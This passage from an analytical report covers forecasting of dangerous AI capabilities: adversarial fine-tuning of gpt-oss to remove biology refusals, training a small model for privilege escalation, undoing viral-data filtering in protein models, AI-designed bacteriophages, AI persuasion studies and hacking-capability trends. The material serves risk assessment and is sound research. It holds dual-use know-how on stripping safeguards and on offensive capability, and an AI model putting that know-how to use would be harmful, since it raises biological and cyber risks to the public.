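| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three | Below the baseline of 36.4% |

Before the extra training, gpt-oss was already better than the other open-weight models on the last test, but scored zero on the first because it refused to answer. On SecureBio's four tests, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models, so an attacker could probably get more out of them than this comparison shows.

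The hacking version did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3. On five cyber ranges, no model, including o3, completed any scenario without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitating successful attempts and two ways of choosing among several tries, but none of these added more than four points.

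Letting the model retry many times would help, but slowly. They fitted the results to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. When α is 1, this is the formula for independent attempts that gave the RepliBench scores. If α were 0.5, a hundred attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. With the fitted values, the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses could afford that, but 367 attempts on a live network would be hard to hide.

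### Why biology improved more than hacking

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to fewer refusals and to the browser. Neither could help much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the hacking version made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

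The score on the long-answer test jumped from zero because the model stopped refusing, so the jump is weak evidence of what the model had learned. But gpt-oss rarely refused the other three biology tests, so any improvement on those must have come from searching or new knowledge. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to fewer refusals and to browsing, and some to greater skill in biology, so newly learned facts can account for only a small part.

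The protocol tests fit this reading. Wallace and colleagues made training data for finding mistakes in protocols because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind the experts on this task. After training, it still fell short of them. Giving the model a browser may not help much with such a gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search for answers in their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody seems to have tested directly whether the same is true of large models.

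More training text might have added more knowledge than reinforcement learning did. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the removed documents could raise the scores further. But they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general skill whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They conclude that an attacker might not gain much quickly from extra biology text. The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion, because halving a dataset removes far less than the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did, and the two models may differ in other ways.

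In hacking, the model failed mostly through errors that had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, made errors in calling its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches or guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent work, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix these problems. On their account, weak general skills were limiting the hacking score, and more knowledge of hacking would not help the model until those skills improved.

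The experiment was a serious attempt, but not a true worst case. METR (2025), which reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9 of them. One led OpenAI to correct a protocol test that had overestimated performance. OpenAI concluded that neither version reached the "High" level of danger in its safety policy, but METR notes that the company has not published the thresholds for that level, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The study also excluded richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

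### Training models to persuade

Persuasion is less obviously a severe hazard than biological weapons are, but governments and researchers worry about its use in elections and influence operations. It is also a useful comparison because a persuasive conversation is short and needs no tools.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group, in percentage points.

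Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points, or 1.83 among open models to which the researchers had given identical chat training. Among commercial models, whose developers had all trained them differently, the increase was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need

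10^(3.50 / 1.59) ≈ 160

times as much compute to get the same gain from scale. The changes between the two versions are private, so this shows that post-training matters a great deal, but not that OpenAI trained the model to persuade.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence also increased the effect, from 8.34 points when it was simply asked to be persuasive to 10.60 points, a 27% rise. Prompts based on moral appeals did worse than the simple request.

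Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two kinds of targeted training. In the first, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the best. This added an average of 2.32 points for two open-weight Llama models.

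The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 to about 9 points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much training compute. Across all the models, the persuasive effect rose on average by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so 50 times the compute would add about 2.7 points (1.59 × log₁₀ 50), roughly as much as the reward model did.

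But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose among its replies. Fine-tuning the small model itself did not work, so Hackenburg overstates the result in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), which says that very small models can be fine-tuned to match the persuasiveness of huge proprietary systems. The experiment shows that a small model can produce very persuasive replies some of the time, and that a larger model can recognise them. It leaves open whether a reward model as small as the Llama could have recognised them too. Needing the larger model may not matter much to a propagandist, because models as strong as the 2024 GPT-4o are now easy to get.

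The reward model added much less to commercial models, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. Similarly, extra training helped the hacking version of gpt-oss little where the developer had already done a lot of training.

### AI against expert persuaders

The models in that study are now old, and it had no human persuaders for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations with a model or a human. The human persuaders included finalists and semifinalists of major international debating competitions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid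 hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI systems beat every group, leading ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. Some of the debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them and still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

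The researchers prompted these models to use a particular strategy but gave them no extra training in persuasion. The models' ability to beat the experts was therefore a by-product of the training their developers had already given them, though that training may have unintentionally rewarded persuasive answers.

The advantage came mostly from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This may explain why size matters so little for persuasion. A small model can also write long replies quickly, even if more of its claims are wrong, and participants in the study were bad at noticing wrong claims.

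The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. So a high score for one conversation is only loosely related to lasting influence, which might require many conversations with people who have no reason to keep talking.

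### How general skill can limit targeted training

A simple model shows why targeted training might do more for persuasion than for hacking. Suppose an attack needs n ordinary steps, such as reading output or fixing a failed command, and the model gets each right with probability g. It also needs specialised hacking knowledge, which is sufficient with probability h. If everything has to succeed, and the steps are independent,

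chance of success = gⁿ × h.

Training in hacking can raise h to at most 1, so the chance of success can never exceed gⁿ. Suppose the model completes each ordinary step 95% of the time (g), and training raises its success rate on the hacking part (h) from 50% to 100%. On a task with 5 ordinary steps, overall success rises from 39% to 77%. With 50 ordinary steps, it rises only from 4% to 8%, because even a model that hacks perfectly will probably fail at one of the ordinary steps.

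A long task is also harder to learn from, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 4-step task often enough to learn from it, but completes a 20-step task only about once in 27,000 attempts. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) reports a possible example from the defensive side of security. Reinforcement learning did not help a model with 1.7 billion parameters learn to write secure scripts, and made it worse on some measures. It did help after the model had learned from worked examples. The researchers stopped the failed run early, so the evidence is thin, but they note that work in other domains also suggests a model needs a minimum level of skill before reinforcement learning helps. A trainer can partly solve this problem with worked examples, easier exercises or credit for partial success.

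One weak reply does not ruin an attempt at persuasion the way one failed step can end an attack. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.30 points, so the effects of claims add up, whereas the chances of success at each step of an attack multiply. Nearly every conversation also produces a measurable change of opinion, large or small, which gives the trainer feedback even when the model is poor at persuasion.

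General skill still matters for persuasion, since larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same training. Task length alone doesn't explain the difference between the cases. Finding a mistake in a protocol takes a single answer, but gpt-oss still did worse than the experts after training on that task. A model can also lack knowledge or judgement that the available training data doesn't teach.

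### A small model trained to hack

One experiment shows that the limit does not apply to all technical work. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to do one hacking task, privilege escalation. The model starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and has to gain full control of the machine. They first trained it on successful attempts by a larger open-weight model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each verified success.

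The test had 12 scenarios, which each model attempted 10 times.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Success within 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 40.8% | – |
| After learning from examples | 79.2% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained for the task | 80.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 66.7% |

In the ECI formula with a slope of 0.1, an increase from 40.8% to 93.3% corresponds to about 30 points of general capability, or around two years of frontier progress at the recent pace. With a slope of 0.2, it corresponds to about one year. The test's real slope is unknown, but either figure would be a large residual for a model this small, and predicting its success at privilege escalation from its general score would give a badly wrong answer.

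The skill was narrow, however. Ten of the 12 scenarios involved types of weakness that the model had practised, though with different programs, passwords and file locations. Normann and colleagues deliberately kept one type out of the training, and all of the trained model's failures came from that scenario. It failed 6.7% of its 120 runs, or 8, so it must have succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts at that scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time without being trained for this particular test.

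Normann and colleagues' task is short, and a program can check the result, so it resembles the five-step case more than the fifty-step one. The starting model succeeded often enough to learn from its own attempts. It was probably less well trained for agent work than gpt-oss, which left more room for improvement. Practice made it faster as well as more successful, which suggests that targeted training can improve ordinary steps such as managing time, at least in the setting where the model practises. In the simple model, training on one kind of task can raise g for that task. gpt-oss was therefore limited partly by how much a few hundred varied challenges could teach it.

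The result gives some support to the sceptics who attribute Claude Mythos Preview's jump to hacking practice, because it shows that reinforcement learning can sharply raise a hacking score. But gaining control of one weakly configured machine is much easier than writing a new browser exploit or taking over a network.

A gain is separable only if general performance also holds steady. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence from a small security model. Reinforcement learning raised its scores by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points on two tests of reasoning about cyber threats, while most other benchmarks changed little. Its score on MMLU's computer security questions fell by 2.4 points, and its scores on two general tests that require combining several facts rose by 36 and 45 points. The training mix also included mathematics and instruction-following,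 so the gain was not limited to cybersecurity, and answering questions about threats does not show that a model can hack.

### What newer models change

The levels OpenAI measured in 2025 are out of date. Newer models are well ahead of o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and hacking ability has improved even more. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model could finish a cyber range unaided, but by July 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 5 could usually finish one of AISI's. Anthropic says the model had no deliberate cyber training. The ranges were different, but if general failures held gpt-oss back, we would expect this kind of improvement from a model that makes fewer of them.

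The same reasoning makes OpenAI's reassuring result a poor guide to newer open-weight models. As their general skill rises, so does the most they could achieve in a long attack, and hacking practice that added almost nothing to gpt-oss could add much more to its successors. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. They also warned against judging each release only by how little it adds to the models already available, because a series of small improvements can make open-weight models dangerous even if no single release stands out.

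## Biological design models that have no general score

Most biological design models can't get a score on a general benchmark because, unlike even small language models, they can't read the questions. Their developers train them on genomes, which are long strings of four chemical letters, or on proteins, which are strings of about twenty kinds of amino acid. The models learn to predict missing letters, much as a language model learns to predict words. They pick up patterns that biologists use to estimate the effect of a mutation or to design a sequence that does not occur in nature. The same abilities might help someone make a virus more dangerous, even though the model may be unable to answer a simple question about history.

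Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and a model that handles only DNA can't take a test written in English. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. Entering zeros for the tests a genome model can't take would rank it below every language model on the list, but that ranking wouldn't measure what it could do with a virus.

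Without a general score, researchers can't predict a biological model's hazard score or calculate a residual. But they can still test whether the model's skill with dangerous viruses is separable from its skill with the rest of biology.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The best-known genome model is Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and the chip maker NVIDIA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs (letters of genetic code) from every major branch of life. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the data included more than 128,000 whole genomes. In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, the model was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones, without being trained for that task.

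NVIDIA lists a version with 7 billion parameters and one with 40 billion. The larger one took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the rule of thumb that Ren and colleagues used. That is less than 1/200 of the 6 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example of a very large language model. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute indicates the capability and risk of such tools, so a rule that covers only models above a compute threshold might miss dangerous ones.

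Evo 2's developers published its parameters, code and training data. As a precaution, they had excluded from the data all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals, plants and fungi), but kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria.

The exclusion seems to have worked. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when prompted for viruses that infect humans. The BRCA1 result shows that the model remained useful for human genetics.

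But there is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare it with, so nobody knows how well the model would have performed on these viruses without the exclusion, or whether the exclusion made it worse at anything else. For the same reason, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* could show that further training restored some of the excluded capability, but not what share of the loss it restored.

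### Protein models with and without viruses

The UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators ran the missing comparison on protein models, which are much cheaper to train. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test calculated the rank correlation between each model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. The table shows how much that correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

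| Proteins tested | Gain with size, unfiltered | Gain with size, no viral proteins in training | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

In the unfiltered models, skill with viral proteins rose almost as much as skill with other proteins. Within this narrow field, then, hazardous skill tracks general skill when the developer does nothing to prevent it. Filtering weakened this link for viruses without affecting the gains on other proteins. Filtering had more effect in larger models, as it did with language models.

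The averages don't show how much the filter's effect varied between viruses. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting protein sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. For some other families, the change in those predictions was close to zero. A developer who looked only at the average could think the filter had worked on a virus that it had barely affected.

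The filtering was also easy to undo. Given suitable data, restoring the lost performance took at most about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. By the same rule of thumb for compute, that is less than half a percent of the compute used to train the model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect a much larger model better, though the cost would be rising from a very low base. Relearning slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth as much as it improved performance on viral ones.

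These tests measure prediction, and a model that predicts the effects of mutations well can't necessarily design a working virus. Still, the result is evidence against relying on filtering as a safeguard for small open-weight models.

### Viruses designed by genome models

Evo 2's ability to design whole genomes was at first only theoretical. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, nobody had built any of its genomes and tested them in living cells, and many of the published tests might have measured recall of similar sequences in the training data.

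Later in 2025, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* answered the first objection. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design variants of a well-studied bacteriophage. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, and some killed bacteria faster than the natural virus did, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. Combinations of the designed viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one.

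The preprint only partly answers the second objection. It reports substantial evolutionary novelty in the 16 viruses, but Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026) notes that all of them are closely related to an existing virus. Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, calls the work an important milestone but points out that bacteriophage genomes are relatively small.

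The experiment itself posed little danger because bacteriophages don't infect people. But it was the first time anyone had used AI to design complete, working viral genomes, and the models used have no general capability score. A government that monitored only the models at the top of Epoch AI's list would not have anticipated this.

Designing these viruses is still far from designing one that could cause a pandemic. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, found that biological models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease, which depends on the whole infected organism as well as the virus. The Stanford team that made the bacteriophages nevertheless suggests preparing now for a related model that could design viruses that infect vertebrates. When the study appeared in *Science* in August 2026, two biosecurity experts at Johns Hopkins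 University warned in a commentary that it raised urgent safety and security questions, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

### How many tools raise concern

Evo 2 is one of hundreds of biological tools, and its developers took more precautions than most. In 2025, the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced ones. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of these as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. Nearly half therefore raised some concern.

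Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of these are fully open. Those percentages match 13 of 57 tools and 8 of those 13, so they almost certainly come from the same survey and don't independently confirm it. In a wider count of 375 tools, only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards.

A "Red" rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to misuse, not a hazard score from a test. The ratings also can't show how quickly the danger is growing. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building a version that it will update continuously. The survey covered only leading tools, so the share of all biological tools that are of concern may be lower.

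The survey shows that dangerous capability in biology isn't confined to the few companies that can afford frontier language models. GovAI points out that a fairly large number of research groups in many countries build biological design models. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a similar argument about military AI, where the Ukrainian armed forces use models with only millions of parameters. They take the view that targeted training matters most, concluding that specialised data and efficient methods can produce dangerous systems with far less compute than frontier models use.

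### Whether general models are catching up

If general models come to match specialised ones at biological design, general scores will become more informative about this hazard. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, to test whether Claude Opus 5 matches specialised models, using two tasks with unpublished data that the model can't have memorised.

The first task used RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Opus 5 received RNA sequences with measurements of some property, but wasn't told what the property was. It had to predict the measurements for other sequences and then propose new sequences that would score highly. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people with strong backgrounds in machine learning and biology. Opus 5's average score beat three-quarters of them on both prediction and design. On one measure, predicting the measurements of the best sequences, one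 of its eight attempts beat the top human.

Opus 5 had no information about what the sequences did, so knowledge of particular organisms could not have helped it much. To succeed, it had to analyse data, build a suitable predictive model and choose designs sensibly, which are skills it also needs for ordinary technical work. A general model could therefore gain a biological capability as a by-product of general skill, by building a small specialised model whenever it needs one.

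In the second task, the model had to judge whether modified versions of a virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. The virus is harmless, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy. Opus 5 did better using its own reasoning and knowledge than a simple application of ESM-2 did. ESM-2 is the family of protein models that the AI Security Institute retrained without viruses. But it is an older family, and an expert could probably get more from it, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 beats the best specialised tools.

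Among Claude models, the results mostly followed general capability. On the shell task, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 and did at least as well as Mythos 5, which has about the same general score. Anthropic describes each test as an early, necessary but insufficient indicator of design ability.

Results differed on a longer project, in which Anthropic asked its models to run a 24-hour protein design campaign with a budget of $10,000 and deliver 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to establish a difference, but they suggest that models with equal general scores can differ greatly in practical usefulness for biology. This weakness in Opus 5 had little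 to do with biology, and short tests had not revealed it.

### Experts, agents and specialised tools

Some researchers think the danger from biological tools is overstated. A review by Hooker and others at the AI company Cohere, first posted in December 2024, found that studies of the danger were immature and often speculative, and that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. The bacteriophage work has since shown that the tools can do more than was clear then, but specialists with a laboratory did that work.

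Most people could do little with Evo 2 if they downloaded it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, writes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that users of advanced tools often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts, interpret technical output and combine several tools. This need for expertise limits who can misuse the tools, but general AI agents are getting better at much of this work.

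Some early evidence suggests that agents can help. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents and found that they could manage initial interactions with biological tools. This is well short of completing a design project, and Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of design ability.

In the earlier formula for an attack's chance of success, gⁿ × h, g is the agent's chance of getting each ordinary step right, n is the number of those steps, and h is the chance that the specialised tool does its part. If there are 20 ordinary steps and a better agent raises g from 90% to 97%, gⁿ rises from 12% to 54%. The attack becomes about four and a half times as likely to succeed, even though the tool and h haven't changed.

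A biological tool with no general score can still become more dangerous as the general scores of the agents using it rise. Testing the tool once at its release would miss this increase, as would testing the agent without the tool. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends evaluating the two together. It also recommends checking whether agents can rebuild restricted tools from published research or restore capabilities that developers had filtered out, since either would let a general model undo others' efforts to keep dangerous capabilities separate from general ones.

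## Forecasting risk from general scores

A language model, unlike a genome model, has a general capability score, which a forecaster can use to try to estimate how much harm the model could do. This takes two inferences. The first is from the general score to a hazard score, such as from a model's ECI to its result on a hacking benchmark. The second is from the hazard score to real harm, such as from a virology test result to what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Either inference can fail while the other holds. For example, a forecaster might predict a test score perfectly without knowing how it relates to the number of successful attacks.

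### Predicting a hacking benchmark

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted the best scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark similar to SWE-bench Pro. We can now compare those predictions with results.

Their method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to general capability over time, using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one:

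Elo = c × release date + d.

The second fits an S-shaped curve from general capability to the benchmark:

score = σ(e × Elo + f).

This is the ECI formula with different symbols, where e is the slope and −f/e is the difficulty. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier models but the curve to all their models. They expected frontier models to follow the same curve as weaker ones, so in effect they predicted that the next frontier model would have a residual of zero.

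Before forecasting, they tested several versions of the method on 38 older models and six benchmarks that did not measure hazards. They fitted each version to the earlier models and used it to predict the scores of later ones. The table shows the root mean square error of these predictions, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight. The general benchmark score in the last two rows is a principal component, like the capability score that Ren and colleagues calculated.

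| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Release date → benchmark | 12.5 |
| Training compute → benchmark | 11.9 |
| Release date → Elo → benchmark | 9.5 |
| Training compute → general benchmark score → benchmark | 10.5 |
| Release date → general benchmark score → benchmark | 8.2 |

Forecasting a general score first therefore improved the predictions made from release dates. Even when Pimpale and colleagues used each model's actual general score instead of a forecast, the typical error across all models was 6.8 points, or 8.0 points with Elo. If scores rise as slowly as they seem to on the Virology Capabilities Test, 7 points is about eight months of frontier progress. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results provide little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year ahead.

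The real forecast used Elo because almost every frontier model has a rating. It includes one prediction for a simple agent and another for the best published agents. The last column gives the best widely reported scores by January 2026, both from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple agent | Forecast for January 2026, best agents | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
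| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | about 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | about 81% |

The forecasts for the best agents were slightly too high for programming and much too low for hacking. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that an agent would reach 90% on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before the interval begins, and it has 93% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge it was given, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress among the best models.

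Under this method, Elo rises in a straight line over time, so ln(s / (1 − s)) does too, where s is the predicted score. Between 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December, this quantity rises by 1.53, or about 0.14 a month. At that rate, the forecast reaches 82% in July 2026, about eight months after Opus 4.5 reached that score.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they fitted their curves mostly to models built before developers began training for long reasoning. But both forecasts used the same Elo trend. If the only error had been underestimating general progress, programming scores should have exceeded their forecast too.

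A better explanation may be that few people had yet tried to build good agents for Cybench. By early 2025, better agents had already raised programming scores a great deal, which is why the two programming forecasts are 33 points apart. The two hacking forecasts are only 11 points apart, which Pimpale and colleagues attributed to a lack of effort. Later hacking scores could therefore include gains from better agents that programming scores already included. Developers may also have started training on hacking challenges, which would produce the same pattern. In both cases, the relationship between general capability and the hazard score would have changed after the forecasters measured it.

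### Doubling times for hacking tasks

AISI follows hacking skill by a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the result was 16 minutes. If this time horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it is

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/T).

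In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

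The February estimate had looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. That check measures how much the estimate depends on each past model, but not how far the next model may depart from the trend. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

Before those two models, general software skill would have been a reasonable guide to how fast hacking ability was improving. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of increasingly long software tasks, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. Adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortens the doubling time to 4 months. One extra model rarely changes a fitted rate by much, so this small change does not mean that Mythos Preview was close to the software trend.

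AISI cannot say how far the newest models are above its hacking trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a low limit that keeps results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

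Such forecasts depend heavily on the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours half the time with 2 million tokens, and tasks of 10.5 hours with 10 million. This is an increase of log₂(10.5 / 3.1) = 1.76 doublings, which would otherwise take ten months at the study's rate. An attacker using five times as many tokens could therefore have had, in early 2026, the hacking skill that a forecaster using the smaller budget predicted for the end of the year.

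Governments have ended up reacting to results as they arrive. After two models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

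### How far open-weight models lag

A government may care less about when the best model becomes dangerous than about when anyone can download an equally capable model and run it without the developer's monitoring. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about the same time in every domain, forecasters could add that lag to the date when a frontier model reaches each dangerous capability to estimate when open-weight models will reach it.

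In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the average lag in general capability since January 2026.

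| What the measure covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| Simulated networks (GLM-5.2) | just under 7 months |
| Length of hacking tasks (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months |
| General capability (ECI) | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |

By these figures, open-weight models lag at most slightly more in hacking than in general capability. The furniture test shows that the lag can reach seven months in a harmless domain too.

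The comparison is less precise than the table suggests. AISI compares individual models, so its result depends on when companies release them. The four-month ECI lag is also a gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

Uncertainty in the scores adds to the problem. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. But the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it would be behind GPT-5, then eight months old, and at the top it would be ahead of every earlier closed model in the data.

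Open-weight models' lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since narrowed, while their general lag seems to have grown by a month from the 3 months that Epoch AI found earlier. That one-month increase is too small to show that open-weight models have been catching up in hacking in particular.

A model can also be only a few months behind the frontier but much less capable, if the best models have just improved sharply. A joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model released in July 2026, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 had completed 16 in the earlier tests, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. But the most capable models now averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, they achieved full code execution against an average of 20 of the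 41 browser weaknesses, while Kimi K3 achieved it against none.

If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, one would have matched the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and November. AISI declined to make that prediction, and it says nobody should apply the lag it measured for hacking to other capabilities. Its caution is reasonable, because every model it used to measure the lag either came before the April jump or fell short of it.

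### The biological thresholds for Claude Opus 5

Developers have to make these inferences before each release, usually with less data than forecasters would like. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind.

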